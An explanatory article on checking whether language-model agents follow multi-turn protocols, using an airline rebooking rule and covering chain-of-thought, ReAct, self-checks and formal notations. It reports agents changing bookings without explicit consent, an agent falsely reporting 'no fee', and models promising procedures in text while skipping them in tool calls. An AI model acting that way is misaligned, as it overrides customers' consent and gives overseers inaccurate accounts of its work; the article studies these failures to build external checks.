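# Verifying that language models follow a specified interaction protocol across multiple turns

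## What it means for a model to follow an interaction protocol

An interaction protocol is a rule for who may do what, and in which order, over a whole conversation. For example, a bank clerk must ask for identification before discussing an account. Companies now give similar rules to the language models they use to serve customers, tutor pupils or run office procedures. Verification means checking whether the model followed the protocol, using a method that does not rely on the model's own account of what it did.

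Developers usually state the rule as a sentence in the model's prompt, the text they supply before the conversation starts. Including the rule there does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

### Agents, tool calls and traces

A chatbot that only produces text cannot change a flight booking, so developers connect it to the airline's systems by describing a set of tools to it. Each tool is a function with a name, a purpose and a list of the inputs it needs. A tool call is the model's structured request to run one of those functions, such as the one that updates a reservation, with the booking number and new date filled in. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". Ordinary code runs the function and adds the result to the conversation.

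OpenAI's *Function calling* divides a tool-calling exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, the model responds with a tool call, the application runs the matching code, the application sends the result back, and the model then either replies in text or makes another call. Several rounds can pass before the user sees a reply.

An agent is a language model placed in a program that passes it messages and carries out the tool calls it writes. Willison (2025) records a shorter definition from a workshop by Hannah Moran of Anthropic: "models using tools in a loop". The code around the model, which routes the messages and runs the tools, is the scaffold. Anthropic distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own process, from workflows, in which predefined code fixes the path. This distinction matters for protocols because the order of steps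 in a workflow can be read from the code, whereas in an agent the model picks each step based on the conversation so far, so the order can differ between runs.

A few more words make it possible to talk about order precisely. A turn is one message or action by one participant, which is also how Jin (2025), in *FASTRIC*, a method for writing protocols into prompts, uses the term. An event is one step of the interaction as a checker records it, a checker being any program that compares conversations with a protocol. "Customer said yes" is an event, and so is "booking changed". Turns carry far more than events do. A customer's message might hold a frequent-flyer number, a complaint about the weather and the word "yes", and a checker concerned only with permission will keep the "yes" and drop the rest. The trace is the ordered sequence of events in one conversation. (Usage varies: Anthropic also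 applies "trace" to the complete record of a test run, with every output, tool call and piece of reasoning in it. A checker extracts its shorter trace from a record of that kind.)

Jin's example is a kindergarten mathematics tutor. The tutor must ask one question, wait, mark the answer, and then ask whether the child wants more at the same level or a change of level. It must never give an answer before the child has tried. The message "Wrong, the answer is 5" is correct marking if the child has already tried the question but breaks the protocol otherwise, so a reader who sees only that message cannot tell whether the tutor behaved properly.

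### A booking and a "yes"

The following sections share an example from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer-service agents in a simulated airline. The simulation has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, a set of tools, a written policy for the agent, and a second language model that plays the customer. Some tools only read the database, such as the one that fetches a reservation, while others write to it. Before any action that updates the bookings, the agent must "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed". The later *τ²-Bench* (2025) keeps this requirement in almost the same words.

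*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) counts protocol violations in an experiment with impatient customers. Its rule is that the agent may look things up at any time, but may change a booking only if the customer's latest message contains an explicit yes. A tool call that changes a booking without that yes counts as an unconfirmed change.

Because the short rule considers only the customer's latest message, a yes lapses when the customer writes again. If the customer agrees and then adds "wait, what about my bags?" before the change goes through, the agent has to ask again. But two changes in a row after a single yes both pass, even if the customer had only one of them in mind. The rule also leaves out the first half of the airline's policy, which requires the agent to describe the change. It is a slightly lenient simplification, but a program can apply it with little room for dispute.

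In the first of two conversations, a customer asks the agent to move booking 123 to March 7. The booking details come from a rebooking that *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) works through step by step. The agent looks up the booking and finds a $200 flight to Los Angeles on March 5. It tells the customer this and that rebooking costs $50, then asks whether to proceed. The customer answers "Yes, go ahead." The agent calls the tool that updates the booking, then reports the new date and the fee. The trace of this conversation has four steps: booking looked up, change proposed, customer said yes, booking changed.

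The second conversation is identical up to the agent's question. This time the customer is impatient and replies with a line that Sikaroudi wrote for simulated customers: "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking." The agent makes the same tool call and sends the same report. The trace now shows that the agent looked up the booking and proposed a change, the customer pushed back, and the agent changed the booking. The booking in the database is the same as in the first conversation, including the fee.

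The first conversation follows the protocol and the second breaks it. In the second, the customer's "just do it" refers to what they wanted before they heard about the $50, and nothing in the reply shows that they took in the fee. The phrase is arguably permission in the ordinary sense, and a human clerk might well have gone ahead too, but the airline asks for a yes to the specific change, presumably to avoid later arguments about what an irritated customer meant. The protocol allowed the agent to restate the change and ask once more. The agent broke the rule whether or not the rule is wise.

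### Answer quality, task success and conformance

People who evaluate agents ask at least three different questions about a conversation, and the pair above shows why they have to treat those questions separately.

They may ask whether the answer was good, meaning accurate, clear, polite, and relevant to what the customer wanted to know. This question is about the agent's messages, and the final report is equally good in both conversations.

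They may ask whether the task succeeded, which depends on the state of the world after the conversation ends. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked. Whatever the agent says, the task succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. In both rebookings, the task succeeded.

Or they may ask whether the trace conformed. Conformance is the property of a trace that it obeys the protocol, whether or not the task succeeded. Here, and only here, the two conversations differ. (Jin uses "procedural conformance" for a score, the share of turns executed correctly up to the first violation. For the booking rule a plain yes or no per conversation is more natural, because one unconfirmed change is already a breach.)

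In the second conversation, the agent reaches the correct final state through a violation, which Cao and colleagues call a corrupt success. An evaluation that checks only the final state gives it full credit. τ-bench works largely this way. Its reward depends on whether the final database matches the expected one and whether the agent's messages contain the required information, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could earn it while skipping the confirmation. The test makes this easy because each simulated customer has a hidden instruction that specifies their wishes so tightly that only one final database is correct. An agent that guesses those wishes correctly produces that database whether or not it asks, and the database doesn't record the customer's consent.

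Violations of some other rules are easier to detect. *τ-bench*'s airline also forbids changes to the flights of a basic economy booking, and an agent that makes such a change will normally leave the database in a state that the evaluators did not expect. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) makes the general point that a forbidden write often fails the task as well, in which case a separate conformance check adds little to the success check. The separate check is most needed for rules that govern how the agent arrives at a permitted result, such as the yes rule.

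An agent can also follow the protocol and still fail the task. Suppose the customer says yes to March 7 and the agent enters March 8. The trace still conforms to the rule about the yes, because that rule only requires permission before the change. An agent that looks up bookings but never changes one also conforms, though it is useless to a customer who wants a change. If the airline wants requested changes to be made, it has to add that as a separate requirement. Conforming to one rule doesn't guarantee an honest answer either. Cao and colleagues end their rebooking example with the possibility that the agent falsely reports "no fee" after charging $50, even though the customer said yes and the date is right.

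### Checking, estimating and proving

Asking whether an agent follows the protocol can mean asking whether it did so in one conversation, how often it does so, or whether it would do so in every possible conversation. Each of these questions needs its own method.

Checking determines whether a single conversation followed the rule, and the verdict covers only that conversation. A program reads the events in the trace in order, records whether the customer's latest message contained a yes, and reports a violation if it reaches "booking changed" without one. This is mechanical once the messages have been turned into events. That conversion is the only difficult step, because a message such as "Yes, but not that one" contains the word "yes" but refuses the change.

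Estimating how often an agent conforms requires many conversations, because the same request does not always produce the same exchange. Yao and colleagues run each task several times from the same starting point. The customer's wording varies between runs, and the agent's replies can vary with it. They report pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that *all* of k attempts at a task succeed. The measure was designed for task success, but it works equally well for conformance. If an agent conforms in nine of ten runs, half of the possible sets of five runs include the failure, so the estimated chance that five conversations all conform is 50 percent.

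A test record with no violations is weaker evidence of compliance than it looks, because an agent that breaks the rule at random in 1% of conversations still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 conversations without a violation. Estimates of the violation rate also apply only to conversations like those in the sample. If every test customer says yes the first time the agent asks, the test provides very little evidence about how the agent treats customers who tell it to stop asking.

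Proving that a language model follows a protocol means showing that it does so in every possible conversation, so no number of test runs without a violation amounts to a proof. The classic proof method is model checking, which Clarke and Emerson (1981) and Queille and Sifakis (1982) developed independently, according to Jin. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them, and a program explores every behaviour that the description allows. The "model" in "model checking" is this mathematical description, not a language model.

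Two states are enough for the booking rule: the latest customer message contained a yes, or it did not. If the scaffold blocks every booking change in the second state, one can show that no sequence of messages and tool calls makes an unconfirmed change to the database, whatever the language model writes. This assumes that the scaffold correctly detects a yes and that there is no other route to the database. The result is about the scaffold and does not show how often the model would attempt a forbidden change.

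Proving something about the language model itself would be more satisfying, and programmers have tools that come close to this for ordinary software. A type checker reads a program's code before it runs and rejects certain mistakes, such as passing a name where the program needs a number. Typestate extends this to the order of operations, so the checker can reject code that reads from a file after closing it. Session types describe the permitted order of messages between participants, and a checker compares each participant's code with that participant's part of the description.

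Sikaroudi points out that these techniques rely on every party being a program that can be type-checked, which a language model is not. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can look through them and find a line that makes a booking change wait for confirmation. The prompt does contain such a line, but the computer processes it as input to a calculation rather than executing it as code.

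Developers can check the form of an individual tool call. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes each call match its declared format, with the right fields and the right type of value in each. But a call with the correct format, a real booking number and a valid date can still come one message too early, before the user has said yes. Engineers can also read and type-check the scaffold, which is ordinary software. In most agents, though, the scaffold doesn't contain the rule that the user must say yes first. According to Sikaroudi, almost every deployed framework leaves such rules in the prompt and offers the model every tool at every turn.

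## Why chain-of-thought and ReAct do not check conformance

When the rule about the "yes" exists only in the prompt, having an agent reason in writing before it acts is an obvious way to make it more careful. Two methods from 2022 made this common. Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write intermediate steps before its answer, and ReAct extends the idea to agents, which alternate written reasoning with tool calls. Both raised scores on the tests of the time, but neither includes a step that compares the agent's next action with the rule and the conversation so far. A person can read the reasoning to see whether the agent considered the rule, which can make it look like a safeguard.

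### Chain-of-thought

A few-shot prompt shows a model some solved examples before the real question. Each example is ordinarily a question followed by its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a worked solution between the two. In their illustration, the model must work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example gave only an answer. When the example included a worked solution, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

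"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested five families of language models with eight handwritten examples that showed the reasoning steps before each answer. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, Google's PaLM 540B solved 18 percent with ordinary examples and 57 percent with worked ones. The gain appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion or more parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and did worse than with ordinary examples.

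Wei and colleagues tested whether the steps in a chain of thought matter or the model just benefits from writing more. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, and in another it wrote the steps after the answer. Both did about as well as ordinary prompting, so the answer does seem to draw on the steps before it. This is the best reason to expect that reasoning about a rule will help a model follow it.

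"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" includes a puzzle in which a coin starts heads up, several people in turn either flip it or leave it alone, and the model must answer whether it is still heads up. Like the booking rule, the puzzle has two states, and each event either changes the state or doesn't. PaLM 540B solved nearly all the puzzles that were as long as the examples in the prompt, with or without worked steps. On longer puzzles, ordinary prompting failed and worked steps helped, although the model still did worse than on the short ones. Chain-of-thought can therefore help a model track its place in a sequence, but it becomes less dependable as the sequence grows.

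Chain-of-thought prompting does not check the model's reasoning steps. Wei and colleagues scored the model's final answers against the correct ones and read the steps by hand only for a sample. Of 50 correct answers from LaMDA 137B, two came from faulty steps that happened to reach the right number. Of 50 wrong answers, 54 percent had steps with major errors of understanding or coherence. Wei and colleagues list "no guarantee of correct reasoning paths" among the method's limitations.

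An airline has no answer key to check a live conversation against. Suppose the impatient customer has just written "just do it", and the agent reasons that the fee is $50, that the customer has agreed, and that it can therefore make the change. The second step is wrong under the airline's rule, but the model still goes on to the tool call. The method would have treated the correct step, that the customer has not said yes, in the same way. *Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026), which proposes a different kind of agent, makes the related point that chain-of-thought stays inside a single run of the model's text and defines no framework for using tools or moving between states.

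### ReAct

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, start from a general description of an agent. (Shunyu Yao, the first author, later led the work on *τ-bench* as well.) At step t the agent has a context

c = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ),

where each o is an observation, meaning whatever the environment sent back, and each a is an action. The agent's policy π(a | c) gives the probability that it takes action a in context c.

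ReAct adds thoughts to the actions a model can take, alongside tool calls. A thought can be any text. It changes nothing outside the conversation and returns no observation, but the scaffold appends it to the context, where it can influence what the model writes next. To answer a factual question, the model writes a thought about what it needs to know, then an action such as a Wikipedia search, and the scaffold adds the search result as an observation. This repeats until the model calls a "finish" action with its answer.

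Yao and colleagues measured the effect of thoughts, actions and observations by writing complete examples and then deleting parts of them. Deleting the thoughts produced an agent that only acted, and deleting the actions and observations produced plain chain-of-thought. All the main tests used PaLM 540B. In ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent finds and uses objects in a simulated house, the agent completed 71 percent of the games with the best of six ReAct prompts and 45 percent with the best prompt without thoughts. The six ReAct prompts averaged 57 percent, so the choice of examples mattered a good deal. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, adding thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1 to 40.0 percent, compared with 59.6 percent for expert humans. ReAct scored higher than chain-of-thought on Fever, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia (60.9 to 56.3 percent), but slightly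 lower on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two or more articles (27.4 to 29.4 percent).

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that ReAct's performance in tasks such as ALFWorld came from the close similarity between the prompt's examples and the task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, affected the results. If the paper is right, an agent that writes sensible thoughts may not be acting because of them.

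The second booking conversation shows what each step of the loop tests. The agent writes a thought that it needs the booking details, calls the lookup tool, and receives the $200 flight on March 5 as an observation. It describes the change and asks whether to proceed. The customer's "just do it" enters the context as another observation. The agent writes a thought that the customer wants to go ahead, calls the update tool, and receives a message that booking 123 is now on March 7. The loop has run as designed, but nothing tested the thought, and the tool call only had to be one that the scaffold could run. The last observation correctly reports the change but doesn't show whether the agent had permission to make it.

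Observations catch some mistakes, such as attempts at impossible actions. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent without thoughts that kept acting as though a pepper shaker were in a sink basin that did not contain one. The game could not carry out these actions, so the context contained evidence the agent could have used to correct itself. Similarly, an airline's tool will return an error for a booking number that doesn't exist. But the tool will carry out a change the user hasn't confirmed, because the change is possible even though the protocol forbids it. A developer could make the update function check for the user's confirmation before it runs, but that check would be part of the tool and would work equally well without ReAct.

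The original tests could not have revealed this problem because they scored final answers and completed tasks. When Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA runs by hand, they found that 6 percent of ReAct's correct answers and 14 percent of chain-of-thought's rested on invented facts or reasoning. Invention accounted for 56 percent of chain-of-thought's wrong answers and none of ReAct's, which is good evidence that observations keep an agent closer to the facts. However, reasoning errors accounted for 47 percent of ReAct's wrong answers and 16 percent of chain-of-thought's. These errors included a loop in which the agent repeated its earlier thoughts and actions.

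### A prompt changes probabilities

The same limitation applies to any method that works only through the prompt, and ReAct's notation is enough to state it exactly. Call a context unconfirmed if the customer's latest message contains no yes. The agent breaks the booking rule when it changes a booking in an unconfirmed context. The probability that a conversation contains at least one such change is

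P(violation) = Σ R(c) · π(change | c),

where the sum runs over all unconfirmed contexts c, and R(c) is the probability that the conversation reaches c without an earlier violation.

A prompt can lower this sum in two ways. It can make unconfirmed contexts rarer, for instance by getting the agent to ask a clearer question so that more customers reply with a plain yes. It can also reduce the probability that the agent makes the change in such a context. Instructions, worked examples and thoughts are all text in the context, and they can only affect these probabilities, even when the prompt spells out the whole protocol, as Jin's FASTRIC prompts do.

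A guarantee requires the sum to be exactly zero, so π(change | c) must be zero in every unconfirmed context that a conversation can reach. No wording of the prompt establishes that. A language model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities never produces an exact zero. A developer can remove the randomness by always taking the highest-scoring token, so that each context leads to one action. But the contexts vary with what customers write, and there are too many to check the action each one leads to.

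Lowering the probability of a violation can still be very useful. If a better prompt cuts the chance of an unconfirmed change from 10 percent to 0.1 percent in each conversation with an impatient customer, the expected number of violations in 10,000 such conversations falls from 1,000 to 10. That might be enough for a rule about tone of voice, but an airline that owes refunds for unauthorised changes may find ten violations too many.

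A guarantee has to come from outside the model. A scaffold that blocks unconfirmed changes provides that guarantee for any value of π, as long as it correctly recognises a yes. A checker that rejects every finished trace with an unconfirmed change ensures that no violation counts as a success, though it doesn't undo the change.

### Asking the model to check itself

The developer could have the model make the comparison by instructing it, before any change, to copy out the customer's latest message and state whether it contains a yes. This is easy to do and may well help. Wei and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model's answer depends on the steps before it. If so, copying the message just before the tool call puts the relevant fact where it is most likely to have an effect.

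A check written in a chain of thought or a ReAct thought is output from the same model that chooses the action. The model may omit the check or get it wrong, quite possibly for the same reason that it would have acted wrongly. Suppose the model mistakes "just do it" for a yes 10 percent of the time. If the mistakes in the check and the action were independent, both would be wrong only 1 percent of the time. But if the model misreads the phrase the same way both times, the check prevents none of the violations. Even a correct check does not block a violation by itself. The model can write that the customer has not agreed and then call the update tool anyway, because an ordinary scaffold runs tool calls without comparing them to the thoughts.

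Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, measured the effect of self-checking on instructions about a single response. Each model reasoned and answered, then reviewed both its reasoning and its answer and could revise them. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with simple rules such as a minimum word count, the review improved 11 of 14 models compared with reasoning alone. On ComplexBench, whose instructions combine several rules that depend on one another, it made 10 of 14 worse. Two of the smallest models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, got worse on both. The permission rule is simple to state, but a full protocol includes conditions on what has already happened, so it is more like the instructions in ComplexBench.

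A developer can enforce the self-check by having the scaffold read the verdict and block the tool call when the verdict is no. Unlike in ReAct, the scaffold then applies the rule, and the model only decides whether a message counts as a yes. Enabe's design also moves the checking outside the loop. The model writes a plan of tool calls, ordinary code carries it out, and a separate verification step evaluates the resulting trace before the model writes its report. In a comparison with ReAct, this design gave more exactly correct answers in 16 of 24 combinations of model and test. These accuracy results don't show how often either design would break a rule.

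### Reasoning and rules for a single response

Three studies from 2025 tested whether ordinary reasoning, as opposed to self-checking, makes models better at following instructions in general, and the results were mostly discouraging. They used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do considerably better. All three studies also cover only single responses, where the rule concerns the form of one text and not the order of events.

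Li and colleagues compared models with and without a prompt to reason step by step. With the prompt, the share of rules followed fell for every model on ComplexBench and for 13 of 14 models on IFEval. The exception, Mixtral 8x7B, improved from 53.0 to 56.4 percent. The size of the drop varied widely. On IFEval, Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2 to 59.0 percent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6 to 90.2. Models that scored higher without the prompt did not always have smaller drops. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86.5 to 79.5, while Qwen2.5 1.5B fell from 35.9 to 31.6.

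Li and colleagues then examined the cases where reasoning changed the result. It helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON (a standard data format), and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times or writing exactly 15 capitalised words. It hurt when the model planned the content at length and neglected a simple limit on length or letter case, and when it added something well meant, such as an explanation after a response that should have contained only a quotation. The second kind of failure has a counterpart in customer service, where an agent that reasons about how to please an irritated customer may skip the confirmation.

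To look for a mechanism, they measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. They averaged the weights the model placed on the rule's tokens as it wrote its answer, then compared runs with and without reasoning. In most cases the average was lower after reasoning. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the small model they examined most closely, the drop was larger when reasoning led the model to break the rule. This fits the idea that the model's own text draws attention away from the rule, although attention weights only partly determine the output.

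Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, found a similar tension in models trained to reason at length. They attached one, two or three rules, each checkable by a short program, to 420 mathematics problems and tested 23 openly available models. The best, Qwen3 14B, followed every rule attached to a problem in 50.71 percent of cases. Responses with longer reasoning followed fewer rules, but this could be because harder problems call for longer reasoning and the models also followed fewer rules on those problems. A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the length directly. Each time a 1.5-billion-parameter model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The more often they did this, the fewer rules the model followed.

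The two studies disagree about whether the length of the reasoning affects how well a model follows instructions. Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation. The difference may come from the tasks, since Fu and colleagues used mathematics problems and allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens, but neither study settles the question. Fu and colleagues suspected that long reasoning puts too much text between the rule and the answer, so they repeated the rule at the end of the reasoning. The share of cases in which Qwen3 32B obeyed all its rules then rose from 43.81 to 59.29 percent, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70.00 to 63.81 percent. For the airline, this suggests repeating the permission rule shortly before each change instead of relying on one statement of it at the top of a long conversation, although Fu and colleagues tested only distance within a single response.

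The third study, *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), bears more directly on self-checks because it tested whether models follow instructions about their reasoning. It gave six open models 300 questions, each with an instruction such as to use only capital letters, stay under a word limit or write in a particular language. On average, the models followed the instruction 57.3 percent of the time when it applied to the response, but 15.6 percent of the time when the same instruction applied to the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model ever reasoned in capital letters or in JSON on request.

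An instruction to check for a yes before each change is also an instruction about the reasoning, so a developer can't assume that the model follows it just because it is in the prompt. This doesn't mean that models would skip the check 84 percent of the time, because writing in capitals is an odd thing to ask of a model's reasoning, while looking for a yes is a natural part of the task. Kwon and colleagues left out closed models such as Claude and OpenAI's o-series because, as of October 2025, the companies did not provide the full reasoning. A developer who builds on such a model can't see whether the reasoning included the check.

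### Instructions about procedure

In the preprint *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested whether models follow procedures by comparing what they promised with the log of their tool calls in 2,031 sessions. In the opening example, an auditor tells an assistant to open each file individually. The assistant agrees, then summarises all fifty files with one tool call. The six main models, which include Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2024 and 2025.

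None of the six models read the files one by one in any of the 60 sessions that used the default wording. Claude Sonnet 4's output included a promise to do so in all ten of its sessions, but it never did. The default wording that Shin gives is "check these files", which is much weaker than the auditor's instruction. When the prompt said "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied in 90 to 100 percent of sessions, Llama 3.3 70B in 10 percent, and GPT-4o in none. The explicit prohibition made compliance much more likely for most of the models but did not guarantee it.

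Reading files one by one depends mainly on which tool the model picks. Another of Shin's tasks concerns order, so it is closer to the booking rule. The model had to scan a text for personal data, mask what it found, and only then analyse the text. Although there was no batch tool to use as a shortcut, the models followed this sequence in only 4 percent of sessions. In a further task, they had to record a reason for each decision and did so in 97 percent of sessions, so they evidently had no general difficulty with instructions about how to work.

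Shin's explanation is that training rewards text without regard to behaviour. Recording reasons makes a response look more helpful, whereas masking data first does not. Shin also offers a proof that such training inevitably produces a gap between promise and action, but it shows only that a model which follows the procedure and one which ignores it can earn the same reward. This means that the training doesn't encourage models to follow the procedure, not that it discourages them. The high compliance under an explicit prohibition suggests that the gap is far from inevitable. A single correction during the session also brought the models back to the procedure in 30 of 30 cases, although someone had to notice the violation first.

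It is difficult to tell from a model's words whether it followed a procedure. Shin gave nine people the text of 29 pairs of sessions without the tool-call logs. Fifteen of the sessions had followed the procedure, and the majority of raters recognised none of them. Language models that judged the same texts did better. The best reached 60 percent, though Shin describes the language models' figures as preliminary. A program that read the tool-call logs reached at least 95 percent.

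## Writing a protocol that a program can check

A program can't check conversations against the airline's rule as written, because the English sentence is too loose. It doesn't specify how long a yes remains valid or how many changes it covers. A clerk settles such questions by judgement, often without noticing them, but a program must return a verdict on every trace, so whoever writes the specification has to settle them in advance.

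Engineers commonly write such rules as finite-state machines, formulas of temporal logic or session types. All three can express the yes rule. The notations differ in what else is easy to add and which of the writer's mistakes a program can catch.

### A finite-state machine

A finite-state machine is a finite set of states with rules for which event leads from which state to which. Sikaroudi defines a protocol as a machine with five parts:

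P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ)

S is the set of states, A the set of actions, s₀ the state where the conversation starts, and F the set of states where it ends. The transition table δ (delta) lists the states each action can lead to from a given state. If the table has no entry for an action in a state, the protocol forbids that action there. An entry can list several states when the outcome is known only at run time. In Sikaroudi's example of a refund agent, checking a customer's identity leads to "verified" if the check succeeds and "denied" if it fails.

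For the booking rule, the machine starts in "chatting" and has this table:

| Current state | Lookup | Booking change | Customer message with a yes | Customer message without a yes | Transfer to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatting | chatting | no entry | confirmed | chatting | ended |
| confirmed | confirmed | confirmed | confirmed | chatting | ended |
| ended | no entry | no entry | no entry | no entry | no entry |

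In the second booking conversation, the machine is still in "chatting" after "just do it". The agent then changes the booking, but "chatting" has no entry for that action, so a checker can report the violation at exactly that event.

A change made in the "confirmed" state leads back to "confirmed", so two changes can follow one yes. An airline that wants a new yes for each change replaces that one entry with "chatting". If the agent must also describe the change first, the machine needs another state, "proposed", which it enters when the agent gives the details. A yes then leads to "confirmed" only from "proposed".

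Sikaroudi calls a protocol well formed if it meets five conditions, all of which a program can check before any conversation takes place:

- There is at least one final state.
- Final states allow no actions.
- Every entry in the table leads to at least one state.
- Some sequence of actions leads from the start to every state.
- Some sequence of actions leads from every state to a final state.

The machine includes "ended" because the conditions require a final state without actions, and the conversation can continue from both of the other states. If the writer forgot the entry that leads from "chatting" to "confirmed", no conversation could reach "confirmed" and the check would fail. It would also fail if someone added a state "waiting for manager" with no way out. But the conditions only catch mistakes in how the machine is built, so a machine that allowed booking changes in "chatting"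 would still pass all five. A well-formed protocol also always has a route to the end, but the participants may not take it.

### Temporal logic on finite traces

Temporal logic puts conditions on the positions in a trace without specifying states. Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a language for concurrent programs, which may run forever, so its formulas describe infinite sequences. Conversations end, so LTLf, the version for finite sequences, suits them better. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) examine LTLf in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*.

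An LTLf formula is built from propositions, which are true or false at each position of the trace, and the usual ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). To these it adds operators about time:

- ○φ, "next φ", holds at position i if i is not the last position and φ holds at i + 1.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", holds at i if ψ holds at i or some later position j, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.
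- ◇φ, "eventually φ", is short for true U φ: φ holds now or at some later position.
- □φ, "always φ", is short for ¬◇¬φ: φ holds from now to the end of the trace.
- φ W ψ, "φ weak until ψ", is a common abbreviation for (φ U ψ) ∨ □φ. It differs from U in that ψ may never happen, provided φ then holds to the end.

For the booking rule, let *yes* be true at a customer message that contains a yes, *other* at any other customer message, and *change* at a booking change. The rule is then

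(¬change W yes) ∧ □(other → (¬change W yes)).

The part before the ∧ forbids changes until the first yes. The part after it renews the ban whenever the customer sends a message without a yes. If the formula used U instead of W, the agent would violate it when a customer only asked about baggage and never said yes.

If the trace includes the customer's opening request, the second booking conversation has the request at position 0, the lookup at 1, the proposal at 2, "just do it" at 3 and the change at 4. *Other* is true at position 3, so no change may follow until the customer says yes. The change at position 4 therefore breaks the rule.

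The same rule can be written to refer to the past. "φ since ψ" holds if ψ was true at some point up to now and φ has been true ever since, so the rule becomes "at every change, ¬other since yes". According to *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, 2020), formulas that refer only to the past can express exactly what LTLf can, and converting them into finite-state machines takes exponentially less computation. Translating a formula from one form to the other also takes a lot of computation, so to get this saving the writer has to use the past form from the start. The choice hardly matters for one short rule, but it might for a long policy.

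The yes rule doesn't require the agent to change anything, so the airline adds an obligation that the agent eventually makes or refuses every requested change:

□(request → ◇(change ∨ refuse))

A program can detect a violation of the ordering rule at a specific event, but it can judge this rule only when the conversation ends. Without the option to refuse, an agent whose customer never says yes could not obey both rules, because one requires the change and the other prohibits it. A program can test whether any trace satisfies both formulas, but that test would not reveal this problem, because a trace in which the customer says yes can satisfy both.

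Some familiar formulas also change meaning on finite traces. An engineer who wants customers to get regular updates might write □◇update, "always, eventually, an update". On an infinite trace, this requires infinitely many updates, but on a finite one, as De Giacomo and Vardi show, it only requires the last event to be an update, because that event comes after every earlier position. An agent could therefore satisfy the formula by staying silent for an hour, sending one update and stopping.

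### Session types

In both notations so far, the participants appear only in the names the writer gives to events. A session type makes sending and receiving part of the notation. Honda, Vasconcelos and Kubo developed the two-party form in *Language Primitives and Type Discipline for Structured Communication-Based Programming* (1998). They observed that programming languages could describe a single message between programs but had no construct for a series of related messages. They called such a series a session and gave it a type, so that a checker could confirm that one program receives wherever the other sends.

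Honda, Yoshida and Carbone, in *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types* (2008), give the example of a person buying a book. From the buyer's side, the type is

!string; ?int; ⊕{ok : !string; ?date; end, quit : end}.

An exclamation mark means sending, and a question mark means receiving. The buyer sends a title and receives a price. The symbol ⊕ marks the buyer's choice between "ok" and "quit". After "ok", the buyer sends an address and receives a delivery date. The seller's type has sending and receiving swapped, and ⊕ replaced by &, which means waiting for the other side's choice. For repetition, μt marks a point in the type and t jumps back to it.

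A protocol can be written as two mirror images only when it has two participants. If two buyers pool their money to buy from a seller, splitting the protocol into three separate pairs would lose the order of messages across pairs. "Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types" (2008) therefore starts with a global type, which describes the whole conversation from outside, and derives each participant's local type from it by projection.

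Suppose the airline sends every booking change to a human approver, who either applies or rejects it. A global type for the conversation might be

G = μt. Agent → Customer : proposal. Customer → Agent : {yes : H, other : t}

H = Agent → Approver : change. Approver → Agent : {applied : K, rejected : K}

K = Agent → Customer : outcome. end

Projection goes through the global type one message at a time, turning each message into a "send" for the sender and a "receive" for the receiver, and dropping it for everyone else. At a choice, the participant who chooses gets ⊕ and the one who receives the choice gets &. Any other participant has no information about which branch the others took, so it must behave identically in every branch, or the projection is undefined.

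The customer passes this test at the approver's decision because an outcome message follows either way. The approver fails it at the customer's reply because a yes sends the approver a change, while any other reply returns the conversation to the start. The strict condition is arguably too harsh here, since a person who waits for work does no harm. But if the customer could also leave, and the conversation could not close until the approver acted, the approver would wait forever.

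One repair is for the agent to send the approver a "hold" message whenever the reply contains no yes. This still fails the strict condition, because the approver receives different messages in the two branches. A more permissive projection accepts it. Bocchi, Chen and colleagues, in *Monitoring Networks through Multiparty Session Types*, merge a participant's behaviour across branches, and their cash-machine protocol has the same shape: an authenticator tells the bank's server whether a login succeeded, then tells the client, who took no part in that first message. With "hold" added, the booking protocol projects to three local types:

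| Participant | Local type |
|---|---|
| Customer | μt. ?proposal; ⊕{yes : ?outcome; end, other : t} |
| Agent | μt. !proposal; &{yes : !change; &{applied : !outcome; end, rejected : !outcome; end}, other : !hold; t} |
| Approver | μt. &{change : ⊕{applied : end, rejected : end}, hold : t} |

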